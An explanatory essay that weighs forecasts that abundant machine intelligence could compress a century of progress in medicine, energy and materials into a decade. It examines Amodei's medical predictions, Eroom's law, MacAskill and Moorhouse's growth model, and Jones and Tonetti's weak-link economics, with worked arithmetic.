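# What abundant machine intelligence could do for medicine, energy and materials science

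## The forecast and the background needed to judge it

The "compressed century" is the forecast that once AI outdoes human experts at most intellectual work, 50 to 100 years of ordinary scientific progress could arrive in 5 to 10 years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this forecast for biology and medicine in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Others have similar hopes for energy technology and materials science. Sceptics mostly grant that AI will speed up the thinking in research. They doubt that thinking determines how fast progress happens, because cells take time to grow, patients take time to get better or worse, and factories take years to build.

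Amodei's forecast counts time from the arrival of "powerful AI", so slow progress before then does not count against it. By powerful AI he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote employee would, work alone for days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment or human staff. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 Amodei thought this might come as early as 2026. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. People may well disagree about when powerful AI has arrived, since the definition combines several abilities, and a system might prove theorems that no mathematician can yet still be poor at running a long laboratory project.

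The medical results that Amodei expects inside the window are fairly specific.

| Area | What Amodei expects | Where he expects difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Worldwide eradication, which depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Reductions of 95% or more in both new cases and deaths | Some rare, stubborn cancers |
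| Genetic disease | Prevention through embryo screening; cures for most existing patients through safer gene editing | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Reversing damage already done |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain |
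| Heart disease, diabetes, autoimmune disease | Better treatment | Mostly easier than cancer or Alzheimer's |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Finding trustworthy early measures of ageing |

Amodei says that the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology". He estimates what human scientists would achieve by about 2100 and moves the date forward. The cancer entry shows how loose this method is. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that the present pace would eliminate most cancer this century. But at that pace, 13% of the original death rate would remain after a hundred years, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150. The cancer forecast therefore requires more than a century of progress at the current rate. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, and he concedes in the essay that such talk can come across as propaganda.

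### How much thinking can buy

Cognitive labour is the thinking part of work, such as reading, reasoning, designing, coding and analysing, whether people or machines do it. Returns to intelligence are the gains in speed or quality from applying more or better thinking to a task. Amodei adapts this idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Similarly, a laboratory waiting for a cell culture to grow gains little from another brilliant colleague.

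Amodei expects the effect of the extra intelligence to vary from task to task and to fall between two extremes. He rejects both the view that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the view that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better thinking would add very little. He lists five factors that hold research back however much intelligence is available.

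One limiting factor is the speed of the outside world. The biology writer Niko McCarty points out in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, that human cells divide only about once a day and that the routine job of copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. These waits add up because of serial dependence, meaning that researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next. A second factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, so Amodei doubts that a superintelligent physicist would do drastically better without a bigger accelerator. The third is intrinsic complexity. The motion of three bodies pulling on one another by gravity is in general chaotic, and even an enormously capable AI could forecast it only slightly further ahead than today's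 computers can.

The remaining two factors are constraints from humans and the laws of physics. Drug developers must follow clinical trial laws, and people change their habits slowly. Amodei counts nuclear power among the technologies that work well but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Physical laws are stricter. For example, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how much computation engineers can pack into a given space.

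Amodei thinks that speed, data and complexity matter most in biology, with human constraints mattering later, at the trial stage. He argues that, over time, intelligence makes it possible to get around every factor except the laws of physics. For example, researchers might invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slow animal experiment, build an instrument that collects the missing data, or help reform the trial system.

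This makes much of the dispute a question of timing, and here the argument has a gap, because a way around a slow step usually requires slow steps of its own. Somebody must build the accelerator. Researchers must show that a new cell test predicts what happens in animals or people before anyone can safely rely on it, and that takes animals, people and time. McCarty gives the example of the virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to stand in for a living one, which more than a hundred scientists are working towards. It would replace many laboratory experiments, but its builders first need far better measurements of real cells, and McCarty sees the obstacles to getting those as more biophysical than computational.

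### From idea to use

An idea helps people only after it has gone through a fairly long series of stages: hypothesis, experiment, prototype or drug candidate, large-scale test, approval, production and uptake. With a drug, for example, a biologist suspects that blocking a certain molecule in the body, the drug target, would slow a disease. Colleagues test this in cells and animals. Chemists then make a compound that seems safe and potent enough to give to people, and doctors run trials. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results, a factory makes the drug, and eventually doctors prescribe it and somebody pays for it.

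A new battery material goes through similar stages, but the delays are different. A chemist may predict the compound on a computer in an afternoon, but a laboratory still has to make some of it, engineers have to charge and discharge test cells for months, and a manufacturer has to work out how to produce it by the tonne. Testing a new kind of power station at large scale requires a construction project.

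Trials in people have three stages. Phase I mainly tests safety, usually in a small number of volunteers, and helps to settle the dose. In Phase II, doctors give the drug to patients who have the disease and look for first signs of benefit. In Phase III, they try to confirm the benefit in large groups, normally by comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter Phase I win approval, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*. Another review, *Some Aspects and Convergence of Human and Veterinary Drug Repositioning*, notes that the whole process takes 10 to 15 years and that this has barely changed in two decades.

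A review of laboratory-grown tissue models, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, attributes about 75% of drug development costs to candidates that looked promising before human trials but then failed. AI could help in two separate ways, by improving the choice of candidates and by shortening trials. Better choices would mean fewer wasted trials and more approved drugs for the same money. They would not by themselves shorten a successful drug's trials, although a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients to prove it.

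Any acceleration is likely to be uneven because the steps differ so much between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that fields in which a computer can check the answer may advance much faster than those that need scarce equipment and costly experiments.

### The pace that AI has to beat

Fifty years of "ordinary" progress sounds like a fixed quantity, something that would simply happen if everyone carried on as before. In fact research has needed more and more people and money to keep going at the same speed. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this by treating progress as the product of two terms:

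rate of progress = effective number of researchers × research productivity

If the number of researchers rises and progress continues at the same rate, each researcher must be contributing less. The best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimate that productivity has fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole, about 3.5% a year since 1970 for new drugs, and roughly 4% to 10% a year for corn and soybean yields, depending on which research they count.

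Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "researchers" in these figures by dividing total research spending by the cost of a skilled worker, so the number also reflects spending on machines and materials. Cheap cognitive labour would lower the cost of only part of what that spending buys.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis in a newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms that patented more also grew more productive, and that link stayed fairly steady. But the growth that firms had in common, after accounting for patents, declined. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, suggests in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that the causes may include new methods spreading more slowly from leading firms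 to the rest, slower labour force growth, and large incumbents using political influence to hold off rivals.

A patent is a legal claim, though, and firms can file more of them for smaller advances. Bloom and colleagues count transistors and crop yields directly, so a rise in patenting does not overturn their results for chips or corn. The disagreement matters more for what happens after an invention is made. If falling research productivity is the main problem, millions of artificial researchers could offset it, provided their number grows faster than the productivity of each one falls. If Fort and colleagues are right, much of the drag on growth comes from outside the laboratory, and more ideas would not remove it.

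Drug development has had a severe decline of its own. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. The fall came from higher spending on each drug, not from fewer approvals. Approvals stayed between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010 and have roughly doubled since, as Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

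Over the same period, DNA sequencing, automated screening of compounds and computer-aided drug design spread through the industry or became much cheaper, yet drugs still became more expensive to develop, which is awkward for optimists. Scannell gives two main reasons, the first of which is the industry's own success. Old drugs lose their patents and become cheap generics, which now fill more than 90% of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. A new antidepressant has to compete with good ones that cost very little, so companies move on to diseases that have resisted treatment for decades.

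The second reason concerns models, which are the cells, animals and computer simulations that researchers use to test candidate drugs before trying them on people. Scannell says a model has high predictive validity if it ranks candidates in the same order as tests in patients would. Good models exist for bacterial infections and high blood pressure, but researchers have already used them to find drugs for those conditions. The models for Alzheimer's disease and advanced solid tumours are poor, and modestly improving a model generally helps more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many compounds. According to the introduction to Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, AI given data from bad models will produce wrong answers faster.

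Scannell therefore expected AI to have only a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity. That judgement concerned AI as a tool for finding patterns in data, whereas Amodei's powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including inventing better models and methods of measurement. The history of Eroom's law is strong evidence against expecting faster analysis alone to make drugs cheaper. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's version, which nobody has yet been able to try, though the new models would still need to be validated against results in patients.

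Since 2010, drug approvals per dollar have stopped their long fall and partly recovered, though Scannell calls the recovery modest beside the earlier decline. The newer drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. Genetics has helped, since a disease with a simple genetic cause is easier to model well.

Costs have kept rising. The consultancy Deloitte has tracked the largest drug companies since 2010, and its *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. At that rate costs double about every thirteen years, which is slower than Eroom's law. Phase III trials lengthened by another 12% in 2024. Companies' expected return on research spending fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then climbed to 7.0% in 2025. Much of the rebound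 comes from GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, without which the 2025 figure is 2.9%.

Other estimates of the cost per drug range from $648 million, for a set of cancer drugs approved in the decade to 2015, to more than $3.5 billion in *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024). That review also finds recent stabilisation but continuing trouble. Much of the spread comes from differences in method. One widely used estimate, for 2013, is about $1.4 billion in money spent, or $2.6 billion including the return that investors give up while they wait. That lost return is nearly half of the larger figure, so a faster process would also reduce the cost considerably.

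The supply of drug candidates has stopped growing. The number of drugs in development rose every year from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, then fell by 3.9% to 22,940 at the start of 2026, according to figures from the data company Citeline reported in Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. A change in how Citeline collects its data explains part of the fall. Among the top 25 companies, the creation of new drug projects has slowed by 32% in five years while research spending has risen by 45%, the industry analyst Dan Chancellor told Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). He says the companies are holding each candidate to a higher standard before they commit serious money to it, and he does not think they have run out of ideas.

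## How more research effort becomes faster progress

Amodei based his forecast on judgement, while MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, used an economic model of long-run growth to reach a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They argue that once AI systems can do the thinking part of research about as well as people can, a hundred years of progress at the usual rate would probably fit into ten.

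They first estimate how fast research effort could grow, meaning all the cognitive labour that goes into research, measured in human-researcher equivalents. They then estimate how much faster technology would improve as a result. The more serious doubts are about the second estimate.

### Why research effort would surge

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, based on two trends as of March 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. For example, the price of output at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from late 2022, fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (word fragments) in under three years. The hardware available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these trends would let companies run 25 times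 as many copies of a model each year.

Growth like this adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the work. If AI starts out contributing 1% as much research as people do, a year later it contributes 25% as much, and total effort has risen by about a quarter. After another year, AI contributes about six times as much as people do, and total effort is more than seven times its starting level.

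MacAskill and Moorhouse use "parity" for the point at which the AI and human contributions to research are equal. They thought parity likely within two decades and possibly much sooner. In their conservative case, research effort then grows more slowly, because developers cannot get enough electricity to keep making training runs larger. Better algorithms still make models 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the hardware for running them doubles each year. Together these multiply research effort by about five each year, or about 10 million over a decade. (A later passage in the paper gives ten billion for what seems to be the same case, but the listed inputs multiply to 10 million.) In their aggressive case, research effort is multiplied by 100 trillion.

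Even the conservative case rests on fairly bold assumptions. It starts only after AI has caught up with all human researchers combined, and it assumes ten more years of efficiency gains without larger training runs. It also assumes that each extra copy of a model is equivalent to one more researcher.

### Which inputs have changed since 2025

MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on an estimate that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, had grown 4.5-fold a year for the largest models since 2010. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 ×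 10^25, so most of the Claude models took less than five times as much. Three years of growth at 4.5-fold would have meant about ninety times as much. A few Claude models may have taken far more compute than the rest, and other companies may have scaled up faster.

Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. This supports the conservative case, which depends on better algorithms and assumes no growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

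Nobody knows the pace of algorithmic progress very precisely, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse took it to be about threefold a year, meaning that each year developers needed a third as much compute to train an equally good model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower figure by training small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains come to less than a doubling per year, though larger models might have gained more.

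Larger models often gain more from a new algorithm. This is a problem for the conservative case, because if compute stops growing, new algorithms will bring smaller gains than before. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this inflates the usual estimates but expects the correction to be small. In his hypothetical example, a gain of about 3.3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold when compute is fixed.

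Small differences in annual efficiency gains compound over a decade. If better algorithms doubled models' efficiency each year instead of multiplying it by 2.5, research effort would grow about 1 million-fold instead of 10 million-fold.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of running AI at a given level of performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. The same newsletter's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The world has roughly 10 million human researchers, but an agent on a cheap model may be far less capable than a researcher. Companies may also prefer to run fewer agents for longer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving when given far more compute per task than they ever had in training.

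### The idea production function

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation that links research effort and existing technology to the rate of technological progress:

growth rate of technology = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort, A is the level of technology and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Economists usually measure A by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

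The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 2.4, a figure they take from Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to about a fifth unless research effort rises to compensate.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many people working at the same time make twice as much progress. λ is hard to measure because the historical record mixes duplication with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, at which a hundred times as many researchers speed up progress only about thirtyfold. They cite evidence that λ exceeds 0.5, and a study suggesting it could be closer to 1 for AI. Some of the apparent duplication among people may come from fields taking on less able researchers as they expand,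 which wouldn't happen with equally able copies of an AI. But a million copies of one model may tend to produce the same ideas, which would lower λ.

With these values, if research effort grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at λ × 4% ÷ β, or 1.25% a year. At that rate, productivity rises 3.5-fold in a century.

### Fitting a century into ten years

The equation has a convenient property. How far technology advances from a given starting level depends only on the running total of R^λ over the period. To fit a century into a decade, ten years of fast-growing effort must therefore add up to the same total as a hundred years of slow-growing effort. If effort now grows at rate n and must grow at rate m, then

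(e^(100λn) − 1)/n = (e^(10λm) − 1)/m

β has dropped out, because both paths start and finish at the same level of technology and meet the same increase in difficulty along the way.

With n at 4% and λ at 1, the left side is about 1,340. The right side reaches this value when m is about 0.68 (found by trial and error), so effort must rise by a factor of e^6.8, or roughly 900, over the decade. With more duplication, effort must rise much more.

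| λ | Growth in effort needed each year | Total rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 2.0-fold | about 900-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.2-fold | about 2,700-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.8-fold | about 27,000-fold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a lower figure of 600-fold or more, although they use a λ of 0.75. They explain most of the difference in their notes. They assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, which makes progress ten times faster, and then grows by 40% a year, reaching about 620-fold. The 40% is slightly too low, since ten years of 4% growth packed into one year compound to 48%, and correcting it raises the answer to about 1,090-fold. The early jump also makes the target easier to reach than smooth growth would, because the extra researchers work for the whole decade. They give the smooth rate as around 100% a year, but by the formula above, doubling effort every year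 yields only about 80 years of progress.

None of this undermines their conclusion, since even 27,000 is far below 10 million. With λ at 0.75, the conservative case gives about 280 years of ordinary progress in ten years, close to the more than 300 that MacAskill and Moorhouse report. A 10 million-fold rise in effort would fail to produce a century of progress in that time only if λ were below about 0.27.

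The result is more fragile if the equation has the wrong form. In R^λ, every tenfold rise in effort multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, however many researchers are already at work. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative that they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. The growth rate depends on the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold rise adds a fixed amount of speed. This version assumes that AI researchers would first take on the tasks that many can do in parallel. As these ran out, extra researchers would have less and less to do except wait for experiments that must run one after another.

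In this version, a 10 million-fold rise makes progress about 13 times faster by the end of the decade, but only about seven times faster on average, which yields roughly 70 years of progress. That leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Setting β back to 2.4 to account for it cuts the total to a little under 40 years, which would still be extraordinary for a single decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this model the case for a tenfold acceleration "no longer seems clear".

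### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The basic equation treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also takes physical work, equipment and waiting, but they offer several replies to this objection.

AI could speed up research by choosing experiments far better. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing them and analysing the results. This would surely prevent many wasted experiments, but each remaining one would take as long as before. Suppose every experiment in a line of research takes a month and depends on the last. A century allows 1,200 of them and a decade only 120, so fitting a century's progress into a decade would require better choices to make nine in ten unnecessary. That may be possible in some fields, but it is harder to imagine when the experiment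 consists of waiting to see whether a treatment delays dementia.

Simulation could remove some of the waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to replace many physical experiments in biochemistry, materials science, robotics and pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs and clears drugs. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which has made more than 200 million predictions. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to match what it did in one year. They also note that laboratory methods still reveal properties that AlphaFold does not, and that these are essential to how drugs work. AlphaFold was also trained on protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. Where such data do not exist, as in McCarty's example of the virtual cell, someone has to produce them first.

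AI researchers could also reanalyze existing data. This is cheap and could start at once, and old datasets probably contain a good deal that nobody has noticed. But old data can only help with questions that the measurements bear on, so they can't show the long-term side effects of a drug that no patient has taken.

The most direct way to run more experiments is to build more laboratories. Abundant machine intelligence would make laboratory equipment more valuable, so investors would pay for more of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move into running experiments, perhaps with AI managers, until robots can take over. In their notes, they give one to three years as the usual construction time for power stations and high-tech factories, and ten months for Tesla's Shanghai factory. Physical capacity could therefore grow a great deal within a decade. This would help most where experiments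 can run in parallel, and much less where each must follow the one before.

Finally, they make an allowance for whatever limits remain. They raise the required growth in effort tenfold, from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The reasoning behind this is in a note, which splits research effort into thinking (C) and physical work and equipment (P):

R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from US data in which labour makes up about 70% of research spending. If P does not grow during the decade, the method behind the 620-fold figure gives about 7,300-fold, so an allowance of ten is about right by that method. With smooth growth, the requirement rises about thirtyfold, from 2,700 to roughly 80,000. Both 7,300 and 80,000 are still far below 10 million.

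More importantly, under this formula, more thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. A laboratory that lost 90% of its equipment could keep up its research effort with 2.7 times as much thinking, and one that lost 99.9% would need only 19 times as much. This is hard to believe for a laboratory that studies living tissue. Labour's share of spending today shows roughly what a little more thinking would add while thinking is expensive, but it is poor evidence of what a million times more would add. In a weak-link model, where a necessary step that stays slow limits the whole process, the gains would be much smaller.

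### A test case in AI research

AI research offers some evidence about how much thinking alone can speed up progress. Its experiments are mostly trial runs that need computing power, and AI already does much of the thinking. The evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that overall progress in capabilities had doubled in a year, while staff informally reported that AI tools had made them twelve times as productive. Limited computing power for experiments could explain the gap, though people may also overestimate their own productivity. METR reports significant uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

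METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, which then explains part of the acceleration. This partly supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction that cheap thinking would lead to more investment in equipment. It also suggests that thinking achieves less when the amount of equipment is fixed.

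The history of neural networks offers a parallel. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that a shortage of hardware held them back more than a shortage of ideas. With more machines to experiment on, researchers might have developed the ideas sooner too.

Estimates differ widely on how much faster the thinking in AI research must get to double the pace of AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses about five times faster, and interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight times. A statement by Anthropic implies something like forty times, which Redwood Research considers much too high.

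The table shows how much these differences would matter if similar relationships held for technology in general. It uses a 10 million-fold rise in thinking over ten years and MacAskill and Moorhouse's other values. Every row except the top one keeps physical inputs fixed.

| More thinking needed to double the rate of progress | Basis | Ordinary progress achieved in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse, basic equation | about 280 years |
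| 3.7-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse, equipment fixed | about 170 years |
| 5-fold | Redwood Research's guess | about 130 years |
| 8-fold | AI Futures Project model | about 85 years |
| 40-fold | Anthropic's statement | about 35 years |

These are rough extrapolations. The last three rows may be too optimistic because they come from estimates about making the same researchers think faster, which generally helps more than adding researchers in parallel. Assuming that equipment stays fixed for ten years is too pessimistic. Still, the estimates range from well below a century to well above it, and they come from a field whose experiments need no cells or patients.

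### Why an average century need not include medicine

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow experiments in some fields need not hold back overall progress as much, because overall progress is an average across fields. Even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, they write, the world could get a century's worth of progress from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and fields that rely heavily on simulation. If medicine normally accounted for a fifth of all progress and stood still, the other fields would need to make 125 years of progress instead of 100 to make up for it.

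This is a reasonable defence of the average, but we can't predict any cures from the general argument alone. Productivity could rise 3.5-fold through better software and automated factories while cancer death rates fell no faster than they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be less explosive in drug development, because its experiments are slow and expensive.

The averaging is also complicated because a field that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a note. People do not buy ten times as much of something just because it costs a tenth as much. US farming now makes up less than 1% of national output after enormous gains in productivity. Further gains in a shrunken sector add little to the average, and slow sectors such as health care count for more.

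The decade they describe also starts soon after parity, and they allow that extra research effort might take a few more years to produce new technology. Amodei's list of medical advances depends on faster progress in biology and medicine specifically, and an estimate for technology as a whole cannot establish that.

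## What happens when thinking is abundant and other inputs are not

MacAskill and Moorhouse accounted for scarce equipment with the formula C^0.7 × P^0.3, in which enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of laboratories. Many economists think instead that making a car or a drug takes many tasks, few of which can substitute for the others, so the scarcest one limits total output.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily one input replaces another. Suppose thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to experiments. If σ is 0.5, a laboratory will use only about 5% more thinking for each experiment, so thinking's share of its budget will fall. If σ is 1, the share will stay the same, and if σ is above 1, it will grow.

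Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, take σ to be well below 1. They combine the outputs of all the tasks in an economy or industry like this:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks. When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task with very large output adds almost nothing to the sum, and the tasks with the least output make up most of it. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that an early version of this idea is known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

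Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all spending, while the other tasks carry on exactly as before. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If an input that makes up a share s of GDP becomes unlimited, and the elasticity of substitution σ between it and other inputs is 1/2, GDP is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is under 1%.

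Their other example is all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they assume earns a third of GDP. If infinitely productive machines did this work, GDP would rise by 19% with a σ of 0.3, rise by 50% with a σ of 0.5, and more than triple with a σ of 0.75.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, σ equals 1, so a 10 million-fold rise in thinking with equipment fixed increases research effort about 80,000-fold. If σ is 1/2 instead, with the same 70:30 split, research effort rises only 3.3-fold.

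### A single research project

The same arithmetic applies to time. If a project's steps happen one after another and thinking takes a share s of the total time, instant thinking would make the project 1/(1 − s) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law from computer science. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the table includes those speeds as well as instant thinking.

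| Share of project time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 95% | 6.9-fold | 17-fold | 20-fold |

Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. If machine intelligence speeds up only the thinking, this is possible only where thinking now takes at least 90% of a project's time. If thinking takes 80%, a ten-year project would still last two years, even if the thinking became instantaneous.

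The table leaves out the experiments that better thinking might make unnecessary. But counting working hours can also overstate thinking's share of the time. If a biologist analyses last week's results while this week's cells grow, faster analysis does not make the cells ready any sooner.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. The estimates they cite range from 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that σ between individual tasks must be lower than that. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper.

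To estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks from people, researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, at least 100 tasks needed both in 1950 and today, and to estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

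Firms switch to a machine when it costs about the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in business productivity since then would not have happened.

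These estimates are sensitive to the measured speed of automation. If ChatGPT overstated that speed by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The estimates also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put a similar gap at 5 points or more across industries, and in February they attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

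Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy will spend a fixed share of its output on research, and that research will use the same mix of tasks as the rest of production. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Two things slow this cycle: ideas get harder to find, and the tasks left to people limit total output.

If machines keep improving at their historical pace, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the fastest case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but in the model it marks the point at which machines do every task and none is scarce. In slides for *A.I. and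 Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives a newer version of the fast case in which growth reaches 13%.

The fast case is more an illustration than a forecast, since its economy grows at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the real trend. Even so, the explosion takes around forty years from 2020.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. But if machines improve at the historical pace, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from ordinary growth statistics which one we were on.

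Jones and Tonetti also consider a middle path, where the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then explodes only if each round of automation causes a larger one, which they express as a feedback number above 1. They get 2.06 for the fast case and 0.95 for the historical one, where growth slowly climbs towards 19% a year. The historical forecast is very sensitive to errors because 0.95 is so close to 1. By their approximate formula, halving the measured rate of automation would lower the feedback number to about 0.57 and long-run growth from 19% to around 1.3% a year.

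### Why most of the tasks must go first

Charles Jones argues in the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises output once. After machines are extremely good at those tasks, further improvement adds almost nothing, and growth falls back to the rate at which the remaining tasks improve.

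Suppose production consists of twenty equally costly tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.3. Infinite productivity at seventeen of the tasks raises output about 2.3-fold. Infinite productivity at nineteen raises it 3.6-fold, so the next two tasks add slightly more than the first seventeen did. Output remains limited until productivity is infinite at all twenty.

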